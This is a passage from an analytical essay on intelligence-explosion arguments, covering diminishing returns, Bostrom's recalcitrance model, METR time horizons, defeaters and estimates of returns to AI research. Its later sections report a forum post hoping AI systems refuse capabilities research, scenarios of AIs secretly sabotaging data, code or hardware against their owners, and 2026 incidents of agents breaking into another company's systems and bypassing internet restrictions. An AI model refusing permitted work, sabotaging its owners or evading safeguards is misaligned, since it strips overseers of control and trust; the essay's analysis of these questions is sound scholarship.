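The slow tenth may not stay slow. Yudkowsky observed of his own comparison with a nuclear pile that a neutron-absorbing rod stays where the operator puts it, because uranium bricks do not try to push it out. Intelligent researchers, however, look for ways around whatever holds them up. A laboratory short of computing power, for example, can look for smaller experiments that answer the same question. It may not find any, and some steps, such as watching for a side effect that takes five years to appear, may have no shortcut.

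Thorstad's fourth reason, physical limits, is a source of bottlenecks that intelligence can't remove. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and new semiconductor plants cost billions. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had. Thorstad infers that every route to better AI will eventually run into resource constraints and the laws of physics.

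That inference leaves open when growth would slow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the question of whether AI progress will accelerate from the question of how far it could go before it reaches effective physical limits. A limit on the size of transistors doesn't limit the number of chips or the quality of software. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rely on Moore's law. He expects a self-improving AI to prefer whatever yields gains soonest, since a gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, compounded, amounts to more than 6,000-fold growth in a year. Waiting several years for a new chip factory would be a poor choice by comparison. This assumes that software alone can provide large gains, which Thorstad would dispute.

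### Exponential computing and linear results

Thorstad's fifth reason is that performance has grown at best linearly, while computing power has grown exponentially for decades. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found only linear gains in performance despite exponential increases in computing power in all five areas it covered: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

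The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad argues that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people believe. If intelligence instead rises more slowly than hardware, hardware must grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially, and faster still for intelligence to grow hyperbolically.

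Scaling laws, which relate an AI model's errors to its size and training, seem to support this view. On one well-known estimate, a language model's error is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the computing then reduces the error by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the error takes roughly a million times as much computing.

Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. As Ord pointed out, linear gains in a chess rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning, and a small reduction in a language model's error can separate a system that fails at a task from one that succeeds. The evidence also concerns hardware, whereas an AI that improves AI can work on algorithms. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second, no more than an ordinary personal computer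 performs.

Thorstad also gives the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a separate reason why growth would slow, although it may be part of why performance lags behind computing. He says that this would only relocate the problem. That is true, but if the two reasons overlap, a critic shouldn't count the same slowdown twice.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky had already stated a harsher version of the objection in 2013. In this version, $w$ units of work improve an AI by only $\log w$ units. With natural logarithms, a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 14 units adds only roughly 0.00001 more, so the process ends almost immediately, an outcome he calls an "intelligence fizzle".

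Yudkowsky's main reason for doubting this is the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolving from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, certainly did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. He attributes most of the gain in intelligence to better organisation of the brain. If he is right, large cognitive gains do not always need exponentially more hardware.

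If improvements had become ten times harder at each stage, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But Yudkowsky puts the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at roughly 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans at 1.8 million. Brain size grew linearly or somewhat faster over the whole period.

Perhaps evolution was simply selecting for intelligence much more strongly towards the end. Yudkowsky thinks it probably was, but he argues from population genetics that this can't hide severely diminishing returns. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of size $N$ it takes about

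$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance and takes 875 generations. If the advantage were only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 0.2 per cent and the time more than 26,000 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the one before, evolution would nearly have stopped. He admits one exception. If people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large reproductive advantage, and the fossils would then overstate the returns.

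Yudkowsky then argues that an AI could use each gain in intelligence to obtain the next, a form of feedback that evolution lacked. Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as hominids became cleverer. Farming, science and computers later helped people make further discoveries, but never let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. If natural selection got steady returns despite being slow and blind, Yudkowsky expects an AI with this feedback to get accelerating returns.

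This is decent evidence that returns didn't collapse up to human level. It can't show what happens above that level, and the record is indirect, since it preserves skulls and tools rather than reasoning ability. Better tools may also come from accumulated culture, which would fit Chollet's argument. The lineage is also our own, so any luck it had is subject to the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described. Still, a critic who says that cognitive gains always need exponentially growing inputs has to explain why evolution seems to be an exception.

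### Thorstad's two objections to the Turing example

Chalmers had much less evidence, mainly his comparison of Turing's designs with an average person's. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained and there were few bottlenecks. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1940s and still expect them to fall.

He also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

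Chalmers could drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, as he does in his general version of the argument. Thorstad thinks the Turing example would then fail for two reasons. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, so they may have no design ability to compare with his. It also isn't clear that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, since his designs are evidence that he was far better. These objections remove the main support for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that it is false.

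### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced proportionality with two quantities. *Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement, or the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $O$ optimisation power and $R$ recalcitrance. Intelligence rises quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes in, if improvement is easy, or both. Recalcitrance can also fall as work proceeds. The middle of a jigsaw puzzle is hard, for example, but the last pieces are easy because there are few places left for them.

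At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to contribute more than its project and the rest of the world combined the "crossover". After that, every gain in intelligence adds substantially to the effort that produces further gains. If the system supplies all the effort ($O = I$) and recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then $dI/dt = I/k$, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead falls as $1/I$, then $dI/dt = I^2$, which is hyperbolic growth.

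Bostrom's numerical example starts with a constant outside effort that doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance to fall as $1/I$. At the crossover the system contributes as much as everybody else, and total effort is twice what it was. Let $x$ be capacity as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and $t$ the months since then. The solution is

$$x = \frac{2^{t/18}}{2 - 2^{t/18}}.$$

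Capacity doubles after 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, exactly when it would have doubled once at the old pace. Thorstad reports both figures correctly. He also repeats the book's figure of 17.9 months for a thousandfold increase, but the formula gives a figure closer to 17.97.

The result depends almost entirely on what recalcitrance does after the crossover. The table keeps the rest of Bostrom's example and changes only that.

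| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Growth | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | hyperbolic | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | close to exponential | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | close to linear | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The time to the first doubling differs by less than a factor of three between the top and bottom rows, while the time to a thousandfold increase differs by a factor of more than a thousand. An observer a year after the crossover might have trouble telling which row described the world.

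### Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom

Bostrom gives five main reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe real improvements. Engineers could tidy up the first brain emulation, a system could read a whole library, and a project could buy more hardware. But he argues that nothing suggests these gains would be large enough and last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expected improvements to emulations to get harder after a while.

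Participants in an online reading group made similar complaints when the book was new. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, the group's guide to the chapter, one participant asked why a machine that reads very fast wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. The question was a good one, because developers have trained language models on huge amounts of online text from the start. Another comment was that stocks of unused text or hardware can give only a one-off boost.

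Bostrom's other two reasons are that a single missing insight might raise a machine from below human level to far above it, and that a system's general reasoning might suddenly overtake its specialised methods. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hope for an explosion, since Bostrom offers no evidence that either will happen.

Thorstad's last objection is historical. Bostrom's example assumes that constant effort produces a doubling every 18 months, which he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law plus advances in software. Bloom found that the actual effort was far from constant, and Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising.

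He seems to mix two measures. Both men define recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, but Bloom's eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for one more doubling. By 2014 a doubling added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as it had in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If capacity means hardware, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and the growth would still be hyperbolic.

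Thorstad's criticism depends on his separate point that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. If it rises with the square root of computing power, each doubling still increases the research effort by 41 per cent, and growth in the chip example still explodes. If it rises only with the logarithm, each doubling eventually adds too little effort to keep up with the difficulty.

Thorstad also makes Bostrom sound more confident than he was. He says Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff, one lasting between minutes and years, highly likely. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes the chapter as concluding that such a takeoff looks likely, but that Bostrom can't exclude a slow one. Bostrom offered the 18-month example purely as an illustration, but it is the book's only worked case of hyperbolic growth, so it was reasonable to ask what supports it.

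### Sudden and gradual explosions

Some critics complain that Thorstad conflates two hypotheses: that a machine will improve itself beyond all human control within days, and that AI and the economy will speed each other up over years or decades. Much of his case applies mainly to the first. It is implausible that every mine and factory could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, but people and machines could build many factories in twenty years.

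In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside economic claims of the gradual kind, describing them as weaker, highly contentious and worth serious study. This is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it also limits the conclusion, because Chalmers's argument allows for a timescale of decades and so has more in common with the gradual version than with Bostrom's fastest scenario.

Readers of the *Summary* also disagreed about how long the growth would have to last. One thought a few days of explosive growth could be enough, because the decisive change would be people losing their place as the most intelligent agents or their control of the future. The reply was that a brief acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since machines might need to be only moderately more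 intelligent than people to take control, whereas AI++ requires a gap like the one between people and mice. Thorstad's reasons are stronger against the wider gap, because reaching it would take more rounds of improvement, over which diminishing returns would accumulate.

Thorstad argues that if powerful systems emerge slowly, competitors have more time to catch up and people have more time to learn and react, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world.

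### METR's time horizons

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and in 2024 he thought that nobody had. The best candidate since then is the 50 per cent *time horizon*, which METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert typically needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

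To measure it, METR timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of tasks. These ran from one second to sixteen hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and one can write it as

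$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the decline. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original measurements. Across the leading models, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling each year. METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, about a seventeenfold increase a year. Two months later METR corrected its analysis and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, about a third of a doubling, which changes the overall trend very little.

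This looks like what Thorstad asked for, but the tasks cover only software engineering and research, and AI abilities vary greatly between fields. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many jobs. The most serious problem for this debate is that the tests have too few long tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May 2026 METR treated measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the best model had already reached that point. The series therefore can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

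The choice of scale is a problem here too. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of a task. Its horizon is about 69 minutes if that chance is 1 per cent, and about 693 minutes if it is 0.1 per cent. A tenfold longer horizon then corresponds to a rise in reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per minute, much as Hutter's bounded scores become unbounded on another scale. The longer horizon can be defended as a measure because it has practical value outside the test. An employer who can hand over a day's work instead of an hour's has gained a good deal, however little the error rate changed.

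On this measure, at least, exponentially growing inputs have produced exponentially growing results, which counts against Thorstad's claim that the results are at best linear. But developers spent more and more on computing and staff throughout the period, and the rising horizons may reflect only that spending. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed-up partly to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning's share of spending on computing has been rising from a low base, and the author expects the pace to drop again once that share is sizable, in 2026 or 2027. An explosion requires the systems themselves to supply the growing effort, so there would be much better evidence for one if horizons kept doubling after spending on people and computing had levelled off.

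## The view that an explosion would be prevented or declined

Machines might be able to build better and better successors but never do so. Superintelligence would then not arrive, even though the premises of Chalmers's argument would remain true, because they are conditional on there being no defeaters. Chalmers was inclined to think this a more serious obstacle than diminishing returns.

### Situational and motivational defeaters

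Chalmers assumes that anyone who has a capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He calls unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages, *situational* defeaters. His *motivational* defeaters are unwillingness to create the next system and active prevention by someone who opposes it. Both kinds can occur at any stage.

| Stage | Disaster | Shortage | Unwillingness | Active prevention |
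|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to AI | A world war ends most research | Investors stop paying for bigger models | The public loses interest in AI | A treaty bans the research |
| AI to AI+ | A pandemic closes the laboratories | Power stations can't supply the computers | Companies settle for selling human-level systems | A government shuts down the leading project |
| AI+ to AI++ | AI+ systems fight a war with each other | Each generation needs more energy than anyone can supply | AI+ systems decide that successors would harm them | One AI+ sabotages the others' research |

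Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of some resource. Chalmers accepted that this could happen here, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and he thought these systems would probably find new supplies too. He worried more about disasters, including those that AI systems might cause. Prinz suggested that beings who simulate our world might end it. But Chalmers's conclusion allows centuries for an explosion, so a war that set research back fifty years would hardly affect it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, though he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any.

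### Why an AI might not want a successor

According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It), AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. But an AI with a goal also has a reason to keep that goal. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares the situation to being offered a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones, which hardly anyone would accept. If an AI can't be sure that a more capable version would share its goal, the two incentives conflict.

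The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, bases a detailed argument on this conflict. When he writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it did. The argument applies a familiar case for human worry about AI to the machines themselves:

1. Alignment, or getting a capable AI to pursue the goals its maker intended, is hard.
2. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
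3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even at others' expense.
4. So a more capable system with different goals endangers its maker, whether the maker is a person or a machine.
5. So an AI that understands this won't build a more capable system until it can align it.

Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it gives its successor the same objective, and that objective rewards each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. A shared objective that counts all their clips could avoid this, but an AI doesn't necessarily pursue the objective its training rewarded. In one experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the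 keys, although half were useless. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In the same way, the first paper-clip machine might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The first machine can't easily write its real goals into the second, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

This is a good argument against training a new system from scratch, but an AI could improve in safer ways. Salib concedes that moving to faster hardware would be relatively low-risk, though he argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a great increase in speed might itself change the AI's priorities. The point about the factory is weak, since companies already buy chips for their models. Salib also warns that exact copies might compete with each other if each cares only about its own output.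 Copies that care about the total number of paper clips, whoever makes them, would not have this problem. So Salib's argument does little to rule out a speed explosion or rapid growth in the number of AI researchers.

An AI could also proceed in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level systems might start with a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. But the risk would accumulate. If each of the 49 generations in Chalmers's steady series had a 1 per cent chance of a serious change in goals, the original goals would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving to the end. A cautious first machine might decline to start the series for that reason, but a less far-sighted one would consider only the 99 per cent chance that its immediate successor is safe.

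Machines may also find alignment easier than people do. A commenter on the forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an artificial researcher could study its own program and the training process that produced it. From the researcher's point of view, that process has already produced one system with the right values, so small variations on it might produce others. The same may be true of emulated people, whom Chalmers expected to keep the basic values of the humans they came from.

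### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that an AI's choice depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the result.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, danger, alignment | Improves, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, danger | Improves without stopping | High |
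| Danger, improvement, alignment | Holds back until it solves alignment | Low |
| Danger, alignment, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | Low |
| Alignment, danger, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, danger | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The ratings in the fourth and fifth rows are hard to reconcile. In both rows, the AI has the other two abilities by the time it can improve itself, so it has no reason to wait. An AI would choose to hold back in only two of the six orders.

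Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because ordinary filmgoers understand the danger, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that if alignment were easier than improvement, people would probably solve it soon, and the orders that look dangerous would turn out fairly safe.

He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". No such plateau is visible in the results of 2026, but companies still decide which models to train, so the results don't refute his prediction. Its dependence on AIs having their way makes it difficult to test. Salib also expects AIs to resume improving themselves once they have solved alignment, so their unwillingness would only delay an explosion unless the problem is insoluble.

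### Whether a refusal would last

Developers can also train a system to be unwilling to improve itself. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules of behaviour, reproduces an example of a bad answer, in which an AI calls its own enhancement "quite compelling". In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a trained model replies that its role is to help people, not to work towards its own improvement, and that humans should control any enhancements. These examples show how models talk about self-improvement, but they are poor evidence that a model would refuse to write the code for a better one when its developer asks.

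A trained aversion to self-improvement would not necessarily prevent it either. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses the claim that an AI would have no incentive to improve itself unless somebody gave it one. The survey replies that the benefits would be so useful that even a machine with a programmed "revulsion" to self-improvement might find another way to get them, such as building a separate tool that does the thinking.

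*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* expresses the hope that AI systems will reach this refusal by their own reasoning. Its argument is that a model that speeds up AI research is helping to build its replacement, and that its company will shape the replacement's goals and then discard the older model. One reader described a tabletop exercise, a game in which people play governments, companies and AIs. The AIs in it had goals that conflicted with human ones, and they refused to start an explosion because they doubted that they could control the result. In another game, the American AI stopped improving AI until the companies put people it trusted in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that the argument can persuade people who are playing AIs, but they are much weaker evidence of what a trained model would do.

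The post acknowledges that a company could punish refusals or retrain the model until it complies. A reader who asked about this was told that retraining might not carry over to real work if the system can tell the two apart. Another reader thought that AIs would feel the same pressures as people. Each could reason that some other company's AI would go ahead anyway, and training would favour AIs that believe their alignment methods are good enough. The argument that others will go ahead anyway seems familiar, and it is hard to see why AIs would be immune to it. Companies that want automated research will also keep the models that do it and replace those that refuse.

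### Whether one willing system is enough

Selection matters because a single exception could be enough to start an explosion. Suppose a hundred AI+ systems each have an independent 99 per cent chance of declining to build a successor. The chance that all of them decline is only about 37 per cent. Real systems wouldn't be independent, since thousands of copies of one model would probably make the same choice. That leaves fewer separate chances for an exception, but a willing model would have thousands of willing copies.

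Chalmers considers the reply that an explosion is inevitable if just one AI+ greatly values more intelligent successors. He thinks this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be in a position to control it and block the path to AI++.

An AI+ that refuses to improve keeps its lead over a willing rival only until the rival has built a few generations of successors, so AIs that refuse would have to act quickly. Salib thinks that AIs could cooperate on this better than people do. They might show each other their code or, if they are copies, predict one another's choices. It would also help that there would be few of them at first. To stop people from building a more capable system, they might corrupt research data, add bugs to code or damage hardware. That could prevent an explosion, but it would require AI systems to work secretly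 against their owners.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would monitor and block further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objected that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so by the time one exists, somebody will probably have an ordinary system a level above it. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he doubted that countries could coordinate so well, and a single breakaway project could ruin the plan.

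### The arms race

Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the armed forces or another part of the government might try to stop AI+ because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that they would not, since stopping it would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

This reasoning fits two situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building AI+ whatever the other does, so neither can trust a promise to stop unless somebody enforces it. In a stag hunt, each would prefer to stop if it were sure the other had stopped, and builds only out of fear that the other will. Salib suspects that AI development may be a stag hunt, because a country that expects AI+ to be disastrous gains nothing from being the only one to build it. If he is right, reliable ways to check on other countries would solve much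 of the problem, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a country would still have a reason to build even after confirming that its rival had stopped.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for tools of this kind in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, so it is milder than a 2025 statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety. But the letter's signatories included people who run the companies. The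 Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who signed at the launch.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI labs increasingly agree that progress may soon need to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

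### What people did in 2026

Governments and companies held some systems back that year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. These measures limited who could use finished models, which is different from stopping work on the next ones.

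The companies' own pauses came closer to that. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of its safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but people outside the company were using GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of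 the year.

Amodei went further than the letter in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators were the easiest of the three proposals for a company to adopt alone, because they don't by themselves make it slower than its rivals.

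President Trump refused to slow the industry, saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His government's main agreement with the companies that month, on internal controls and outside auditors, was voluntary. The officers at West Point had predicted roughly this attitude, but not that the companies would ask for help to slow down.

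So far the defeaters of 2026 have only delayed progress. METR estimated that its time horizons were doubling every 89 days. If a two-week pause had stopped all progress at every company, the horizons would have ended up about 10 per cent below their trend and then stayed two weeks behind it. But these pauses were meant to give engineers time to repair safeguards, not to prevent an explosion, so they are weak evidence about what governments could do if they seriously tried to prevent one.

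Prevention would have to last for centuries to defeat Chalmers's conclusion. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting one century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three. A much shorter ban would only delay the explosion, but it could still be worth having if people used the time to solve alignment, perhaps making the explosion safer.

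## What the evidence says about AI improving AI

A ban on building better AI matters most if AI would otherwise cause an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Nobody can measure this for intelligence in general because there is no suitable scale. Measuring it is easier for AI software because researchers can track how much computing power a given result requires and have more than a decade of records. AI systems also now do part of the research.

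### The threshold for accelerating growth

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that a doubling of $A$ halves the computing power needed for the same performance. Let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists often model innovation with an equation of this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k R^a A^b.$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and $a$ describes how much extra researchers help. If $a = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $a = \tfrac12$, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $b$ describes how past progress affects future progress. If $b = 1$, a constant staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If $b$ is lower, the percentage shrinks as the easy ideas run out. For comparison, Bloom's figures for computer chips correspond to a $b$ of about 0.81 if $a$ is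 1.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k' A^{a+b},$$

and the percentage growth rate is proportional to $A^{a+b-1}$. It rises as the software improves only if $a + b$ is greater than 1. Integrating from $A$ to $2A$ gives the time that one doubling takes, which is proportional to $A^{1-a-b}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-a-b}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes a year.

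| $a+b$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 5.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 25 years | 164 years |

If physical limits allowed infinitely many doublings, the whole series in the top row would take only about 6.3 times as long as the first doubling.

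In the middle row, the proportionality thesis holds for software, so each 10 per cent gain produces enough extra research to bring the next 10 per cent in the same time. In the bottom row, where proportionality fails, the software keeps growing roughly as the fourth power of time, whereas Chalmers's halving series hit a ceiling at 21 per cent. This growth is slow compared with an explosion, but a thousandfold gain in 25 years would still fit Chalmers's "within decades".

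Doubling $A$ provides more or faster artificial researchers, but it doesn't make them more intelligent. For an intelligence explosion, the machines would have to use some of their gains to train more capable successors, and capability would have to keep increasing.

### Estimates from past progress

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate the exponents, because the same equation should describe human research. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grows at a steady rate $g_R$, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. That means $a\,g_R = (1-b)\,g_A$, or

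$$r = \frac{a}{1-b} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

The return to research, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. As long as $b$ is below 1, $r$ exceeds 1 exactly when $a + b$ does. So two historical growth rates are enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on, but they don't determine how quickly the doubling times would shrink.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared how quickly software had improved in various fields with the growth in research inputs. They argued from these estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier surveyed methods for estimating the returns to research and applied them to computer chess, among other things. In a 2025 article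 for Epoch AI, Ho and Parker Whitfill added estimates for language models and computer vision. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) modelled the size and speed of such an explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these figures and added a new one.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
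|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one range lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Davidson and Houlden report that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues made in 2024, so the rows are not independent.

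Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of two annual rates of change. The computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance seems to have fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, the rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. The first rate is very uncertain. The cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, but the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate comes from a small set of models over less than two years.

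The second rate depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts people, but the laboratories were also buying more chips for experiments. Suppose computing made up half of the effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has by one estimate. Effort then grew at a rate of 1.03 instead of 0.86, and $r$ falls to 0.90, which implies a slowdown rather than an explosion.

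The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) had already criticised this kind of sensitivity in models by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, in which AI makes the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year. In the simplest such model, growth eventually settles down if an exponent is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above 1. According to the essay, there is no good reason to think that returns estimated today will persist far outside the range of the data. The same objection applies to $r$.

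The essay's other objections apply less well to AI research. One is that a pizzeria with increasing returns will eventually run out of customers, and that new ideas about pizza don't help anyone make hamburgers. Demand matters much less inside a laboratory that uses each product to make the next one. The essay accepts that the feedback might work for scientific research. It even predicts an intelligence explosion, but argues that this is unlikely to lift economic growth to 30 per cent a year.

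### More researchers or better ones

Measuring research effort as a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware, and neither can make up for the other. Efficiency has to improve fast enough for the fixed stock of chips to supply enough artificial labour. The share of research tasks that AI can do also has to grow fast enough, or the tasks left to people will slow the research.

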